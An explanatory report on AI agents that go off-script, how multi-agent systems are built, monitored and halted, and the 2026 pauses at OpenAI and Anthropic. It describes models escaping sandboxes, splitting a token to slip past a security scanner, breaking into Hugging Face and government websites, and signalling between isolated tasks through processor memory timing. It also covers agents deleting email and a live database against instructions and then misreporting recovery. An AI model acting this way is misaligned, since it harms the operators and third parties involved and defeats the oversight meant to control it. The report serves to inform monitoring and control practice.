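# AI agents that go off-script: how often they halt projects, and how groups of agents are monitored and stopped

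## What is a multi-agent system, and what does it mean to halt one?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to take a series of actions towards a goal. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent can search a company's files, edit a program, run it, read the error message and try again without human input between steps. Several agents that share work, messages or resources form a multi-agent system. Software companies and AI laboratories now use such systems for jobs ranging from web research to rewriting whole programs.

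The operator is the organisation or team that runs the agents and is responsible for them. Sometimes agents do things the operator did not ask for or permit, and the operator has to stop them. Timing matters because agents act directly on real systems. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* classes payments, deleted records and sent messages as irreversible, and argues for monitoring programs that halt an agent, or call in a person, while the work is under way. "Halt" can mean anything from refusing one command to cancelling a project, and these meanings are hard to tell apart without some knowledge of how the systems work.

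### Inside a single agent

An agent has two main parts. The model is a trained neural network that takes in text and produces text. The harness is the software that connects the model to its tools and determines which actions it can take. The model can only request an action, such as deleting a file, and the harness then carries out the request or refuses it. An instruction to stop is therefore worth little if the agent can still use its tools, as Homeland Security News Wire notes in *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*.

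In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working folder and permissions, and the user's request. The model then produces either a final message to the user or a tool call, such as a command that prints the contents of a file. If it produces a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The loop continues until the model produces a message with no tool call, and control returns to the user. One request can take hundreds of tool calls.

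An agent's trajectory is the full sequence of its messages, reasoning and actions on a task. The model may not have access to all of it, because every model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation grows too long, Codex, for example, replaces the history with a condensed version. An operator who wants to know afterwards what an agent did therefore needs a separate log.

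The trajectory includes the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model produces before it answers or acts. This text often shows the purpose of an action when the action alone may not, but not everyone can read it in full. In Codex, according to Bolin, the harness receives a summary of the reasoning and an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers can decrypt. A company that uses the agent gets the summary, while OpenAI can read the original text when it investigates its own agents.

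Most operators also put the agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what it can reach. The sandbox might allow changes in only one folder, or block internet access. It may not cover every tool the agent uses. Codex applies its sandbox only to its own command-line tool, so if a company connects the agent to its ticketing system or database, that outside tool has to enforce its own limits.

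### An orchestrator and ten workers

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a common way to organize agents. A lead agent, or orchestrator, splits a request into subtasks, assigns them to worker agents that run in parallel, and combines their results. An ordinary program can also act as the orchestrator. Anthropic reports that multi-agent systems use about 15 times as much text, measured in tokens, as a chat does.

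The example used throughout is an imaginary company that wants to move its code to a new system. It sets up an orchestrator and ten worker agents. The orchestrator divides the code into modules and assigns them to the workers. Each worker translates a module, runs the tests and reports back. The workers share a code repository, one access key and a task list. The company has set three rules: workers may change only the new code, must stay out of the live customer database, and may message the orchestrator but not one another.

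The case is modest by current standards. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, recounts how he moved Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another with Anthropic's agents. The original came to 535,496 lines. At the translation stage he ran four groups of 16 agents each, and the whole rewrite took 11 days of continuous work. (Anthropic owns Bun, and Sumner works there.)

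Delegation depends heavily on the orchestrator's instructions. Anthropic found that each worker needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and clear boundaries. When the lead agent in its research system gave short instructions about a semiconductor shortage, one worker researched the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code also offers agent teams, an experimental feature that is off by default. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, each worker starts with the project's general instructions and a task description from the orchestrator, but not the orchestrator's conversation history. So if the company in the example mentions to the orchestrator in conversation that it should leave the billing module alone, the workers don't receive that instruction unless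 the orchestrator passes it on.

Agents send each other messages through mailboxes, which are files on the computer. The harness labels each message as coming from another agent, not the user, and no agent can give consent on the user's behalf. A lock stops two workers from claiming the same task, but Anthropic warns that two workers editing the same file will overwrite each other's changes.

Access rights spread similarly. Workers generally start with the lead's permission setting, and if the user has switched off permission checks for the lead, every worker runs without them too. Workers also load the same connections to outside services as the lead. In the migration, if an access key grants too much access, any of the eleven agents could misuse it.

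### Three ways to go off-script

An agent goes off-script when it acts outside the task, permissions or communication channels the operator set, whether by mistake or in pursuit of the goal. The simplest kind is a malfunction. For example, a worker might run the same failing test two hundred times, or the orchestrator might assign one module to three workers. In these cases, no agent tries to access anything forbidden, and the damage is mostly wasted time and money. Early versions of Anthropic's research system started 50 workers for simple queries and searched endlessly for sources that did not exist.

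An agent can also exceed its assigned scope while still doing its task very well. Suppose worker 6 needs realistic data to test its module. It finds that the shared access key also opens the live customer database, copies some records and finishes the translation perfectly. An operator who checked only the finished code would find nothing wrong.

The remaining kind is communication the operator did not allow. Worker 2 finds a trick that makes the tests pass without a proper translation, and leaves a note about it in a folder of shared software packages. Other workers find the note and use the trick. Each appears to be working alone, and the orchestrator receives ten positive reports.

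Communication between agents is normal when a system is designed for it, and many systems would be useless without it. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it trains and deploys agents that communicate on a shared task through a purpose-built tool. But agents can also communicate without authorisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined how OpenAI's agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board in the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face.

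These kinds overlap, and which one an action belongs to depends on the rules in force at the time. About two minutes into the full translation of Bun, one of Sumner's agents ran a command that sets aside unsaved changes, another ran the command that restores them, and a command that discards them followed. The agents were all working in the same copy of the code, so they were undoing one another's work. This was a malfunction, since he had not told them to avoid those commands. He then had the instructions rewritten to forbid the commands, and the agents resumed. If an agent had run one of them after that, it would have been exceeding its scope.

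### Five scopes of halt

A halt is any stop imposed on agents, by a person or by a program. Its scope can be a single action, one agent's session (its continuous run of work), a job that may include many agents, a whole class of work, or a project or release. In the migration the five look like this:

| Scope of halt | What happens in the migration | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| One action blocked | The harness refuses worker 6's query to the customer database | Worker 6, perhaps by another route |
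| One session paused | Worker 6 stops and waits | The orchestrator and nine workers |
| One job stopped | The orchestrator and all ten workers stop | The company's other agent jobs |
| A class of work suspended | The company suspends every agent job that can reach customer data | Agent work without such access |
| A project or release halted | The company calls off the migration, or withholds the new system | Unrelated projects |

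Blocked actions are the easiest to miscount. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that approves or denies any action Codex proposes to take outside its sandbox. In an illustrative snapshot from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied 7. Codex continued by a safer route after 4 of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other 3.

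That is seven halts if every denial counts, or three if only those that left work waiting for a person count. Under the older setting, where users approve such actions by hand, the same work would have stopped 720 times. Trębacz and colleagues note that the ratios will vary with the task and the settings. Any figure for how often agents "get stopped" also depends on what counts as a halt. A halt can extend beyond a single action, since OpenAI's system ends the whole trajectory after repeated denials.

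A session can pause as a routine step or be stopped after an alarm. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes a routine pause, in which a run waits while a person or a policy approves or rejects a sensitive action. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a service that reviews customers' agents and can cut off a conversation after an alarm. The review runs alongside the work, so a harmful action may already be complete when the stop arrives, and the stop does not undo it. The alert includes a field that marks the request as paused, but OpenAI cautions that this confirms only that the block was recorded, not that execution stopped. There is no general way to resume the conversation.

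Within a team, a stopped agent may start again when another agent messages it. The lead in a Claude Code team can ask a worker to shut down, but the worker can reject the request with an explanation. The user can also stop a worker directly from the keyboard. If the lead later messages a worker that is no longer running inside the same program, the harness restarts the worker, restores any saved conversation and gives it the message as its next prompt. In the migration, worker 6 may not stay stopped unless somebody also deals with the orchestrator.

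Stopping the whole job avoids this, provided the operator can treat the job as a single unit. OpenAI built a way to do that for its research systems, called Control Room. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*, a job might be a training experiment, a model test or a large batch of data processing, and it carries a single identifier across every model it uses. Once somebody stops the job, the models produce no further output for it. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that the underlying process may keep running without new model output through the controlled system, and a file transfer that an agent had already started could still finish.

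The two widest scopes, a single project and a whole class of work, are management decisions more than technical ones. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused a class of work: one type of training for its latest models intended for release. It also kept a single project on hold, its largest planned training run of that type, while other research continued.

So "the agents were stopped" can mean very different things. In the migration, it could mean that the harness refused one database query and worker 6 was busy again a second later, or that the company has abandoned the project. Even when the scope of the stop is known, an operator has to check whether the agents can still use their tools, whether any process is still running and what the agents changed before the stop. Homeland Security News Wire recommends testing the first two in advance with a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation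 tells its agents to stop and then checks that they have lost access and are doing nothing. It recommends running the drill while the agents are working as a team. A drill on worker 6 alone would miss the orchestrator, which can restart it.

### Customers, staff and test subjects

Agents work in three settings, and the operator's power to stop them differs in each. When agents are deployed to customers, control is usually split between the AI company, which can cut off the model, and the customer, whose software runs many of the tools. OpenAI therefore tells customers whose agent it has stopped not to send out any further actions and to check the changes already made.

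Agents used by a company's own staff work on its internal systems, often on long-running jobs. At Anthropic, according to its guide *Building effective human-agent teams*, agents help maintain a codebase day to day. They sort feedback, write and review code, and report on progress, while people set the goals and review the output. Whether a use counts as internal depends on whose view one takes. If the company in the migration rents its model from OpenAI, its engineers are internal users to the company but customers to OpenAI.

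Agents being trained or tested are a separate group from the agents customers use. A laboratory may deliberately remove safeguards during training or testing to find out what a model can do. The tests behind the July incident ran without the production harness, safety classifiers and automatic reviewer that customers' agents have. OpenAI later measured how readily a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure in the same kind of test, and found that the tendency could fall more than a hundredfold with the harness and standing instructions of its public product. This is the company's own measurement on one kind of test, but if it is even roughly right, a count of halts among test agents is a poor guide to how often a business will have to stop the agents it buys.

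## How often have AI laboratories had to halt their own work?

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped parts of their own research in 2026 after agents had gone off-script. If each stop that OpenAI described separately counts as its own halt, OpenAI halted work seven times and Anthropic once. The usual count for OpenAI is lower, and KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* describes a September pause as the company's second in three months.

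| When | What stopped | Trigger | Length | Condition for restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before mid-July | OpenAI: internal use of a long-running model | The model got round its sandbox and a security scanner | Unknown; limited access was back several weeks before 20 July | New safeguards, which OpenAI tested on replays of old failures |
| July | OpenAI: research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | The Hugging Face attack | Varied from job to job | A separate check of each job |
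| July to August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face attack, with Astra's capabilities as a further reason | Two weeks | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same two reasons | Longer than the two-week pause | Evidence of good behaviour from smaller runs |
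| From 7 August | OpenAI: work that fell short of new security rules for Astra | A capability threshold | Many jobs still on hold on 18 August | A move to more secure environments |
| Disclosed 31 August | Anthropic: external cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Unauthorised actions by Claude | Several weeks for the training environments | Unclear; tighter limits on access and internet traffic came with the pause |
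| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI: tool-using work on its most capable models | A model in training reached the internet | 11 days | Break-out tests, repairs and no live internet access |
| Late September | OpenAI: the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October | Poor results in internal safety tests | Indefinite | None known |

Reinforcement learning, which appears repeatedly in the table, trains a model by having it attempt tasks, scoring the attempts, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. To train an agent this way, a laboratory has to let it act with tools repeatedly and reward it for finishing tasks. This makes training a likely time for an agent to go off-script. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) describes months of incidents in which models working on training tasks broke into outside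 systems to look for answers.

### The long-running model

The earliest halt involved an unreleased OpenAI model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's first internal use of the model, which was limited and monitored.

One task was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat program. The contest's instructions are to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. Its sandbox blocked outside access, so it spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and posted the results. Earlier models had given up at the same point.

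OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method, so stopping the agent did not keep the method from spreading. Six later record entries cite it, including one from Anthropic's model Opus 4.7, which the firm Prime Intellect was evaluating on the same contest.

In another case, while working on a problem, the model noticed that other systems had privately submitted successful solutions, and it tried to retrieve them from the evaluation's servers. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token, a string of characters that works much like a password. The model then split the token into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them while the program was running, so the scanner never encountered the whole string. It openly described this in its comments to the user and in its chain of thought.

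After incidents like these, OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to retain its instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole trajectory. It then replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity.

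"Low in severity" understates some of these cases. In one of the missed cases, the model tried and failed to log in to other employees' computing environments, for no good reason. In another, it issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill in its own environment, but the command timed out and nothing happened.

OpenAI restored limited access based on these tests, and on 20 July it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since. But the fix covered only internal use of one kind of model. The Hugging Face attack began in a test run, and according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company did not at that stage monitor every training and test run in which models used tools.

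### After Hugging Face

In July, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Fortune (2026) reported that they also broke into the systems of four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

OpenAI first stopped frontier models in its research clusters from producing output for any job that could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, which covers most agent work. Because the rule depended on what a job could do, nobody had to work out which agents had misbehaved before stopping them. Engineers restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then went through the workloads one at a time. Some restarted under the new controls, while others needed changes first.

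OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments, attack them to find weaknesses and extend its monitoring. It held back its largest planned run for longer while it used smaller runs to gather evidence about how its models behaved. The large run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Fortune reported that work on customer products continued in the meantime.

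### A halt without misbehaviour

On 7 August OpenAI paused more work, this time because of what a model might be able to do. The company's Preparedness Framework, its own set of safety rules, requires stricter safeguards once a model reaches certain levels of dangerous capability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that, after internal tests of Astra, then unreleased, the company said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. OpenAI slowed Astra's development and paused internal activities that did not meet the stricter security requirements. It moved safety and alignment research to more secure environments first, and eleven days after the pause a significant number of jobs were still waiting to move.

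A perfectly obedient model with the same skills would have triggered the same rule. This makes a threshold halt easier to plan for than one caused by misbehaviour, since a laboratory can watch a model's test results climb and prepare the secure environment in advance. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* notes that OpenAI had already tightened its controls in June as its models neared the top level for biology. An ordinary business that rents its agents has no real equivalent of a threshold halt, so estimates of how often such a business will have to stop work should exclude these halts.

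The break-in plainly led to the suspension of research jobs, and the threshold to the Astra pause. The cause of the rest of the August slowdown is less clear. OpenAI gave both reasons for the two-week pause and the hold on the largest run. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company also stressed that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in. Both causes probably contributed to each of those two halts.

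### Anthropic's pause

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), published the day after OpenAI's August announcement, reported Anthropic's initial position that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for such a pause.

*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) appeared less than two weeks later. In its own post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic says that it halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. (An environment is a simulated setting, with tools and tasks, in which a model trains.) This pause was narrower than OpenAI's because it didn't cover the lower-risk environments. Still, Anthropic's reversal is a reason not to put much weight on a laboratory's assurance that it doesn't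 need to stop.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" across the leading laboratories instead of ad hoc decisions. The 2026 halts were largely ad hoc, as he suggested. Apart from the Astra threshold, none followed a rule that an outsider could have read beforehand to predict when work would stop or restart.

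### The September pause and the government websites

On 20 September a model in training at OpenAI exploited a configuration error and reached an outside chatbot from an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. A monitor detected this, but the run did not stop automatically. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that shutting it down by hand took about two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and other tool-using work on its most capable models.

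Much of the press gave a different cause. OpenAI announced the pause on Friday 25 September, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing several incidents involving US government websites. Business Day and other outlets that carried the Associated Press's story reported the two announcements together, which made the pause look like a response to those incidents.

The dates suggest that the escape explains the halt better than the government incidents do. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's later statement that it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The pause therefore began on 20 September, the day of the escape and five days before the public announcement. The government incidents dated from earlier months, though they may have added to the pressure on the company.

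Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* describes one government incident in which OpenAI's agents found developer keys that gave access to data at the US Department of Education, but collected only public information. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, said separately that agents which appeared to be OpenAI's had tried and failed to hack into one of the department's websites. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and the department said it had found no sign that the site or its databases were affected. In another incident, agents found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, and republished it elsewhere.

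OpenAI also disclosed that an agent assigned to summarise public data on medical spending had gained unauthorised access to the website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the site blocked one route, the agent tried another. Chetan Arora, a software and cybersecurity specialist at Monash University, told The Indian Express that a monitoring system should treat that sequence as a red flag.

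Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* reports that in October Anthropic disclosed that Claude had exploited basic software flaws to run commands, submitted forms it should not have, and bypassed restrictions on public data. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to recall seeing someone who matched the description, and left the name and contact fields blank. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact, and it responded by restricting some kinds of internet access while models are in testing.

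An agent that misbehaves unnoticed doesn't cause a halt at the time. Anthropic discovered its cases in late September, after the events, and OpenAI was also reviewing months of past activity. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity involving its agents, while the most generous count of halts was seven. The two numbers measure different things, and one halt can cover many incidents, but the gap is large enough to show that the number of halts is a poor guide to how often agents go off-script.

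### How OpenAI restarted

OpenAI had said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It assigned teams of its own agents to break out of the research environments to find out which safeguards were missing.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI cut many of the links between its models and the internet but kept some for logging, measurement and authentication. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the agents found flaws in almost all of these services that gave them limited internet access. They also escaped from virtual machines, which are simulated computers meant to isolate a program from the real computer underneath. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* adds that the agents worked out how to communicate between isolated tasks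 by changing what was in a processor's short-term memory and timing how long it took to load.

Some of the flaws affected software used well beyond OpenAI. One was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the flaw could have let attackers run their own code on affected systems. Bun, the tool that Sumner rewrote with 64 agents, uses Brotli.

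The exercise gave OpenAI some reassurance, because its agents found no route to the internet that they could trivially exploit while hiding from the company's monitors. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, after making repairs and improving its monitoring and shutdown systems. It described all this in *Securing our frontier model training environment* on 23 October.

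After the September halt, OpenAI resumed training its models, but without live internet access. They now train in what OpenAI calls an offline world, a large stored collection of web pages where they can still use browsers and other tools. The company plans to keep this restriction until its safeguards "justify broader internet access", as Engadget quotes it, but it has not given a date or said what would count as justification.

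OpenAI appears to have decided on its own to restart. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

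When OpenAI announced the September pause, it said it would probably have to "hit pause" again as AI develops and other issues emerge. No further pause at the company seems to have come to light by early December 2026. That is only mildly encouraging, because news of these halts tends to come late. OpenAI disclosed the pause of its long-running model several weeks after the pause had ended, and announced the October restart three weeks after it happened.

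### A cancelled release

Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relays that OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. Cancelling a release is different from pausing a training run, which can resume where it stopped, with time as the main loss. A company that cancels a release has already paid to develop the model and gives up the revenue, at least for a while. Customers who had planned around the model also lose out.

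This was also the halted project that came closest to reaching the public. OpenAI's other halts mostly involved research jobs, but this one involved a product weeks from launch. The agent had a common failing: it did more than anyone asked. Tests caught the problem before customers had the product. OpenAI kept selling agents, and The Indian Express notes that it launched Dots, a new agent for businesses, at around the same time.

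### What the halts cost

OpenAI says its new security standards have brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it has not put a figure on either. Its two main pauses lasted two weeks in the summer and 11 days in September, so a rough estimate of the time lost is 25 days. That is nearly a third of the period from mid-July to 1 October, but this period was chosen to begin with a break-in and end with a restart, which makes the interruption look as bad as possible. The same 25 days are about 7% of the year up to early December. The two pauses did not cover exactly the same work, and both percentages leave out the individual jobs that stayed on hold for longer.

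The cost of finding out what happened is better documented. OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day to review over 50 petabytes of data on past agent activity. AI systems do much of the sifting, and the company plans to devote more computing power to the review. The expense is partly a result of not monitoring the agents closely enough at the time. OpenAI estimates that its new monitors add roughly 20% to the cost of running the models they cover.

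Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, according to Fortune, and it blocked most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

Training offline has ongoing drawbacks that are harder to see. In September an OpenAI security engineer, who posts anonymously, explained why the company could not just unplug its models, as commenters urged. He said that training depends on many different tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers are constantly building, changing and testing the environments. Adler had argued that going further and cutting data centres off from the internet entirely would in effect mean moving research teams into them. He doubted the safety gain would justify the burden for a company that did it alone. OpenAI's offline world looks like a compromise, since it isolates the models and leaves the researchers where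 they are. It is not yet clear whether models trained on stored pages will be as good at using the live web, which matters commercially because OpenAI sells agents that do this.

### From research runs to customers' agents

The table is not a reliable forecast for companies that use agents. The Hugging Face agents lacked the safeguards that customers' agents have, and OpenAI cautions in its October post that models in development may not have finished their safety training.

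Lowered safeguards are a good explanation for the July halt but a weaker one for the rest. The September run was monitored, in an environment meant to have no internet access. The long-running model was in limited use inside the company when it got round its restrictions, and GPT-6.1 Astra was a candidate for public release. In several of the incidents, whatever the setting, an agent met a barrier on the way to its goal and looked for another way through. Business systems are full of such barriers. In the migration, worker 6 might well look for a way around a refused database query.

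The rate of halts cannot be calculated from the eight on record, because neither laboratory has published how many comparable runs finished without one. Eight halts would be alarming in a hundred large runs but close to negligible in a million. CIOL points out that OpenAI has also not released figures on how often it stops jobs through Control Room or how many of those stops were false alarms.

Even a known rate would partly reflect how hard a laboratory looks for incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic found many of theirs by searching old records, and a company that never searches would report none. Google and Meta have also admitted that their agents tried to reach websites in ways that went beyond what they were assigned to do, so the table reflects what two companies disclosed more than how the industry behaved.

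The pauses had only a modest direct effect on a business like the one in the migration, because they applied to research and its agents were running on models that OpenAI had already released. But if the business had planned to move its ten workers to GPT-6.1 Astra in October, it would have had to keep them on the older model, and OpenAI has given no date for the new one.

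## How often do companies stop or withdraw the agents they deploy?

Companies that use agents publish much less about stopping them than OpenAI and Anthropic have published about their own research. The most direct figure comes from Sinch, which sells messaging and calling services to businesses. According to its *Production is where the real story starts* (2026), 74% of large companies that had deployed an AI agent to communicate with customers had at some point shut one down or rolled it back, which usually means returning to an earlier version. The figure does not show how often each company did so. The rest of the evidence comes from a few well-known incidents, some forecasts and other surveys, and one detailed study of agents in regular use.

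### Three incidents, each with one agent

OpenClaw is an agent that people can run on their own computers. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, gave it access to her email inbox and told it to confirm with her before acting. It began deleting her email anyway. In a post that Fortune (2026) quotes, she wrote that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini.

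Yue said the agent had lost her most important instruction during context compaction, which condenses the agent's history, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026). Entrepreneur's *Why Executives Are Suddenly Very Nervous About Autonomous AI* reports that she typed commands such as "Stop Openclaw". The agent continued until she ended the program on the computer, which cut the model off from its tools.

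This halt affected one session of one agent. Yue does not seem to have said how long she left it off. The Entrepreneur contributor adds that multiple organisations have restricted the use of OpenClaw, which would be a much wider halt. However, the contributor names none of them and gives no source.

The Replit incident of July 2025 also involved a single agent, as far as is publicly known. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's programming agent and had told it to make no changes without his permission. By his account, it deleted the live database, then wrongly told him that he could not recover the data. The deletion was complete before he noticed, so stopping the agent at that point would not have prevented it. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, which protects live data even if nobody stops the agent in time.

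An incident involving Kiro, Amazon's own programming agent, is closer to everyday company work, though Amazon disputes what happened. In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud computing division, let Kiro make changes to a system that customers use. The Financial Times reported that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the interruption lasted 13 hours, according to a Reuters summary carried by The Standard.

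Amazon replied that the cause was a misconfigured role, meaning a set of permissions, and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Gizmodo quotes Amazon as calling this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". Amazon also said that the interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had inquired about it.

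The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Overly broad permissions do harm only when somebody uses them, and here an agent did. The Decoder relays that the AI tools reportedly had an operator's permissions and that nobody had to review their changes. AWS made review mandatory only afterwards. Kiro may not have gone off-script, since the engineers had let it make changes and its permissions evidently covered deletion. That depends on exactly what they had asked it to do, which is not public.

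The reported 13 hours refer to the length of the service interruption. There's no report that Amazon stopped using Kiro for any length of time, and the public accounts mention only one agent. The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving Amazon's AI tools, which would be the closest to a repeat in these three cases. Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", according to Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*.

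### Why incident databases cannot give a rate

Several organisations collect reports of incidents like these. ITWeb reports that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database has recorded 30 incidents involving autonomous agents since 2022. But OpenAI alone has disclosed 53 cases in which agents uploaded users' images to outside platforms. A database could reasonably count those as one incident or as 53, and counting them separately could nearly triple the total.

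As with the laboratories' halts, the rate can't be calculated because the total number of agent jobs is unknown. The count of incidents is also unreliable, because databases include only those that somebody noticed and made public. Zack Korman, who runs the AI security firm Embroidery, told ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* that without good monitoring, agents may well be doing unwanted things that a company never notices. Paul Cragg of the security firm NormCyber said that an agent sometimes deletes data or bypasses a control and then reports that the task went fine. Both men work for security companies, which may benefit from such warnings, but OpenAI's late discovery of many of its own incidents supports their claims.

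Even famous incidents take a while to appear in incident databases. Yue's post about OpenClaw drew close to 10 million views in February, but the AI Incident Database didn't create its entry until 18 June, nearly four months later. A chart of recent incidents would therefore tend to show too few in the last few months.

The entries also differ on basic facts. According to OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-written summary for the organisation's incident monitor, the agent deleted hundreds of emails. The AI Incident Database describes only an attempt to delete them. For Kiro, the AI Incident Database lists press articles alongside Amazon's rebuttal but does not resolve the dispute.

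Most importantly for counting halts, the databases focus on harm and near-harm. They probably leave out cases where an operator stops an agent before it does any damage, but may well include those where an agent does damage and nobody stops it. The number of entries could fall because operators have become better at stopping agents or because they have stopped looking for problems.

### Forecasts of cancelled projects

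The best-known number in this area is a forecast from Gartner (2025), a research and advisory firm. In June 2025 it predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of "escalating costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls".

Gartner's 40% figure combines cancellations for very different reasons. A company may drop an agent that followed every instruction because the agent costs more than it saves. Only the last reason, inadequate risk controls, has much to do with agents going off-script, and even then a company might cancel before anything goes wrong. Gartner did not break the figure down by reason, but its analyst Anushree Verma mostly talked about hype, misapplied technology and poor returns, so misbehaviour may account for only a small part of it.

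The announcement also mentions a poll of 3,412 webinar attendees about their organisations' investment in agentic AI. Of those polled, 19% said their organisation had invested significantly and 42% said it had invested conservatively. These figures don't show how many projects companies cancel, so they are not evidence for the forecast.

In May 2026, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2027, 40% of enterprises would demote or decommission autonomous agents because of governance gaps they discovered only after incidents in live use. This forecast is easy to confuse with the 2025 one, which also used the number 40. The 2026 forecast does concern agents that cause trouble, but it counts companies instead of projects, so a company that withdraws one agent out of a hundred would count as much as a company that withdraws them all. It is a separate forecast, and Gartner does not appear to have revised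 the earlier one.

"Demote" here means giving an agent less freedom. Gartner distinguishes four levels: an agent may only read information, may also give advice, may act once a person approves each action, or may act on its own within set limits. In the migration, the company might respond to worker 6's use of customer data by moving it from the fourth level to the third. The worker would carry on, but a person would have to approve every change it makes. This would count towards Gartner's 40%, although it is debatable whether it should count as a halt.

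People also tend to drop the qualifications from forecasts when they repeat them. Gartner's *The Infrastructure Enterprises Need to Support Agentic AI at Scale* predicts that by 2029 at least 70% of organisations using agents in infrastructure and operations (the teams that keep a company's computer systems running) will have a material service, security or cost incident linked partly to insufficient controls. ITWeb reported this more broadly, as a forecast about organisations using agents in production. Gartner's forecast also groups unexpected bills with security breaches.

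So far, larger companies are expanding their use of agents. The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026 (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). Among respondents from organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% said they were scaling agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%.

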